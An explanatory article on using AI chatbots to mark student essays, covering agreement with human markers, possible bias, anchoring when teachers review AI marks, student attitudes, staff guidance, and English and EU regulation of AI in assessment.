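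Comparing a chatbot's marks with one human marker's isn't enough, because human marks also vary a great deal. Suppose two teachers come within five marks of each other on 70 percent of essays. A chatbot that comes within five marks of the first teacher on 70 percent of essays agrees with her as often as the second teacher does. If it does so on only 50 percent, it agrees with her less often than the second teacher does.

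Good agreement on average can also hide bias. If a chatbot gives a quarter of students three marks too few and the rest one mark too many, its average mark is exactly right. But if that quarter are mostly students writing in their second language, the marking is unfair. To detect this, an institution would have to compare the chatbot's errors across groups of students, and repeat the check when the company changes the model. Northeastern requires a committee to review any use of generative AI to grade open-ended work, partly because of the risk of illegal bias.

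The usual safeguard is to have a teacher check the AI's marks. In a January 2026 working paper cited by Wonkhe, Ofqual warns that people who see a proposed mark tend to stay close to it, which is known as anchoring. Ofqual also doubts that people check marks as well as they award them.

An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, also described by Wonkhe, supports this. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten. The researchers told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less and ended up 22 percent further from the right mark. When it was too high, the two groups corrected it equally well.

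The effect is fairly small in practice. If teachers correcting a colleague ended up one mark too low, those correcting the AI would end up about 1.2 marks too low. The experiment can't show how often AI gives wrong marks, but it does suggest that a teacher's sign-off gives the least protection to students whose marks are too low.

Checking properly also uses up most of the time saved. Suppose a teacher spends 15 minutes on each of 60 essays, or 15 hours in all. If the AI proposes marks and she approves each in five minutes, she saves ten hours. But reading a 2,000-word essay takes about eight minutes, so she can't have read them all. According to Ofqual's paper, a full human review of every response leaves no efficiency gain.

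A safer method is for the teacher to mark first, then compare her marks with the AI's and reread the essays where they differ widely. Ofqual says that marking in parallel avoids anchoring. This may catch mistakes, but it takes longer than marking alone, so it won't reduce anyone's workload.

Universities in England and Wales also have a legal reason to be careful. The ombudsman can't overrule a mark that rests on academic judgement, meaning a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Jim Dickinson argues in the Wonkhe article that this protects universities only if an expert formed an opinion. A student who disagrees with a mark of 58 can therefore still ask whether the examiner formed a view of the essay.

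### What students make of it

Many students dislike the idea of AI teaching and marking. In a survey of more than 3,800 students in 16 countries, reported by Inside Higher Ed, 55 percent said that overuse of AI in teaching devalued education. The word "overuse" makes that statement easy to agree with. It is more telling that only 18 percent thought courses mainly created and delivered by AI were more valuable than traditional ones. Dickinson says that students tend to vehemently oppose AI marking when asked about it, but he distrusts such questions because they don't specify what kind of marking or whether a person is involved.

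MeriTalk SLG reports that half of American high-school students in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey said AI made them feel less connected to their teachers. That could lead to more cheating if Pope is right that students who feel they belong are less likely to cheat. But the finding doesn't show that anyone broke rules, and the students may have been thinking of their own use of AI as much as their teachers'.

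It is still unclear whether teachers' use of AI makes students less willing to follow the rules, and Anthropic lists the question for future research. But there are reasons to expect some effect. Students in Kim and colleagues' interviews excused themselves by saying that the instructor didn't care, and a comment that a chatbot obviously wrote makes that easier to believe. One British student told HEPI that AI was misconduct for students "but lecturers tell us they use it," and called this "very mixed messages."

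Researchers could test this cheaply by adapting the UBC survey, which asked students to choose between imaginary assignments. They could add a line saying that the instructor marks with AI, or that she reads every essay herself, and measure how much it changes students' temptation to use AI. Handing in a chatbot's essay would still be dishonest if the teacher were a hypocrite, but she would have a harder time persuading the class that there was a good reason for the rule.

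### Rules for staff

Schools regulate teachers' use of AI much more loosely than students'. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 American teachers in early 2026. Eighteen percent had received formal guidance on using AI for at least one of ten tasks, and another 48 percent had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation. For grading and feedback, 58 percent had received no guidance. Among those who had some, 36 percent said it encouraged them to use AI, 10 percent said it discouraged them and the rest said it did neither.

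Universities' rules on how teachers may use AI differ widely. Southern New Hampshire forbids staff to use chatbots "in place of authentic, human-centric feedback." Northeastern has strict rules on grading with AI, including a committee review, but only asks instructors to consider telling students how they use AI in assessment. *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) found that Imperial College London had strict policies for students but no firm guidance for lecturers, some of whom use AI to help with marking.

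In November 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students, began to address whether teachers use AI honestly. Its *Making AI work for students* (2026) advises universities to check the quality of AI-supported materials and feedback, and to tell students clearly where and how staff used AI to produce them. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (McVitty, 2026) reports that separate guidance from the regulator says there must be oversight wherever staff use AI to give feedback. *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026) quotes the regulator's warning that undeclared AI use undermines confidence in standards, "particularly where institutions and academics are not transparent."

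The European Union has gone further and passed a law, the AI Act, which classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate what students have learned or to monitor students for forbidden behaviour during tests. Companies that make such systems will have to manage the systems' risks, show that they are accurate enough and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools and universities that use them will have to put competent people in charge of that oversight, and tell students when a system helps to make decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

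A program that only writes worksheets falls outside both categories. The Act also exempts some systems that do a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence a decision. A program that proposes marks for a teacher to approve probably wouldn't be exempt, especially if teachers tend to keep the marks it proposes. A teacher privately pasting essays into an ordinary chatbot is harder to classify, because the Act's categories depend on what a system is meant for, and general chatbots aren't made for marking.
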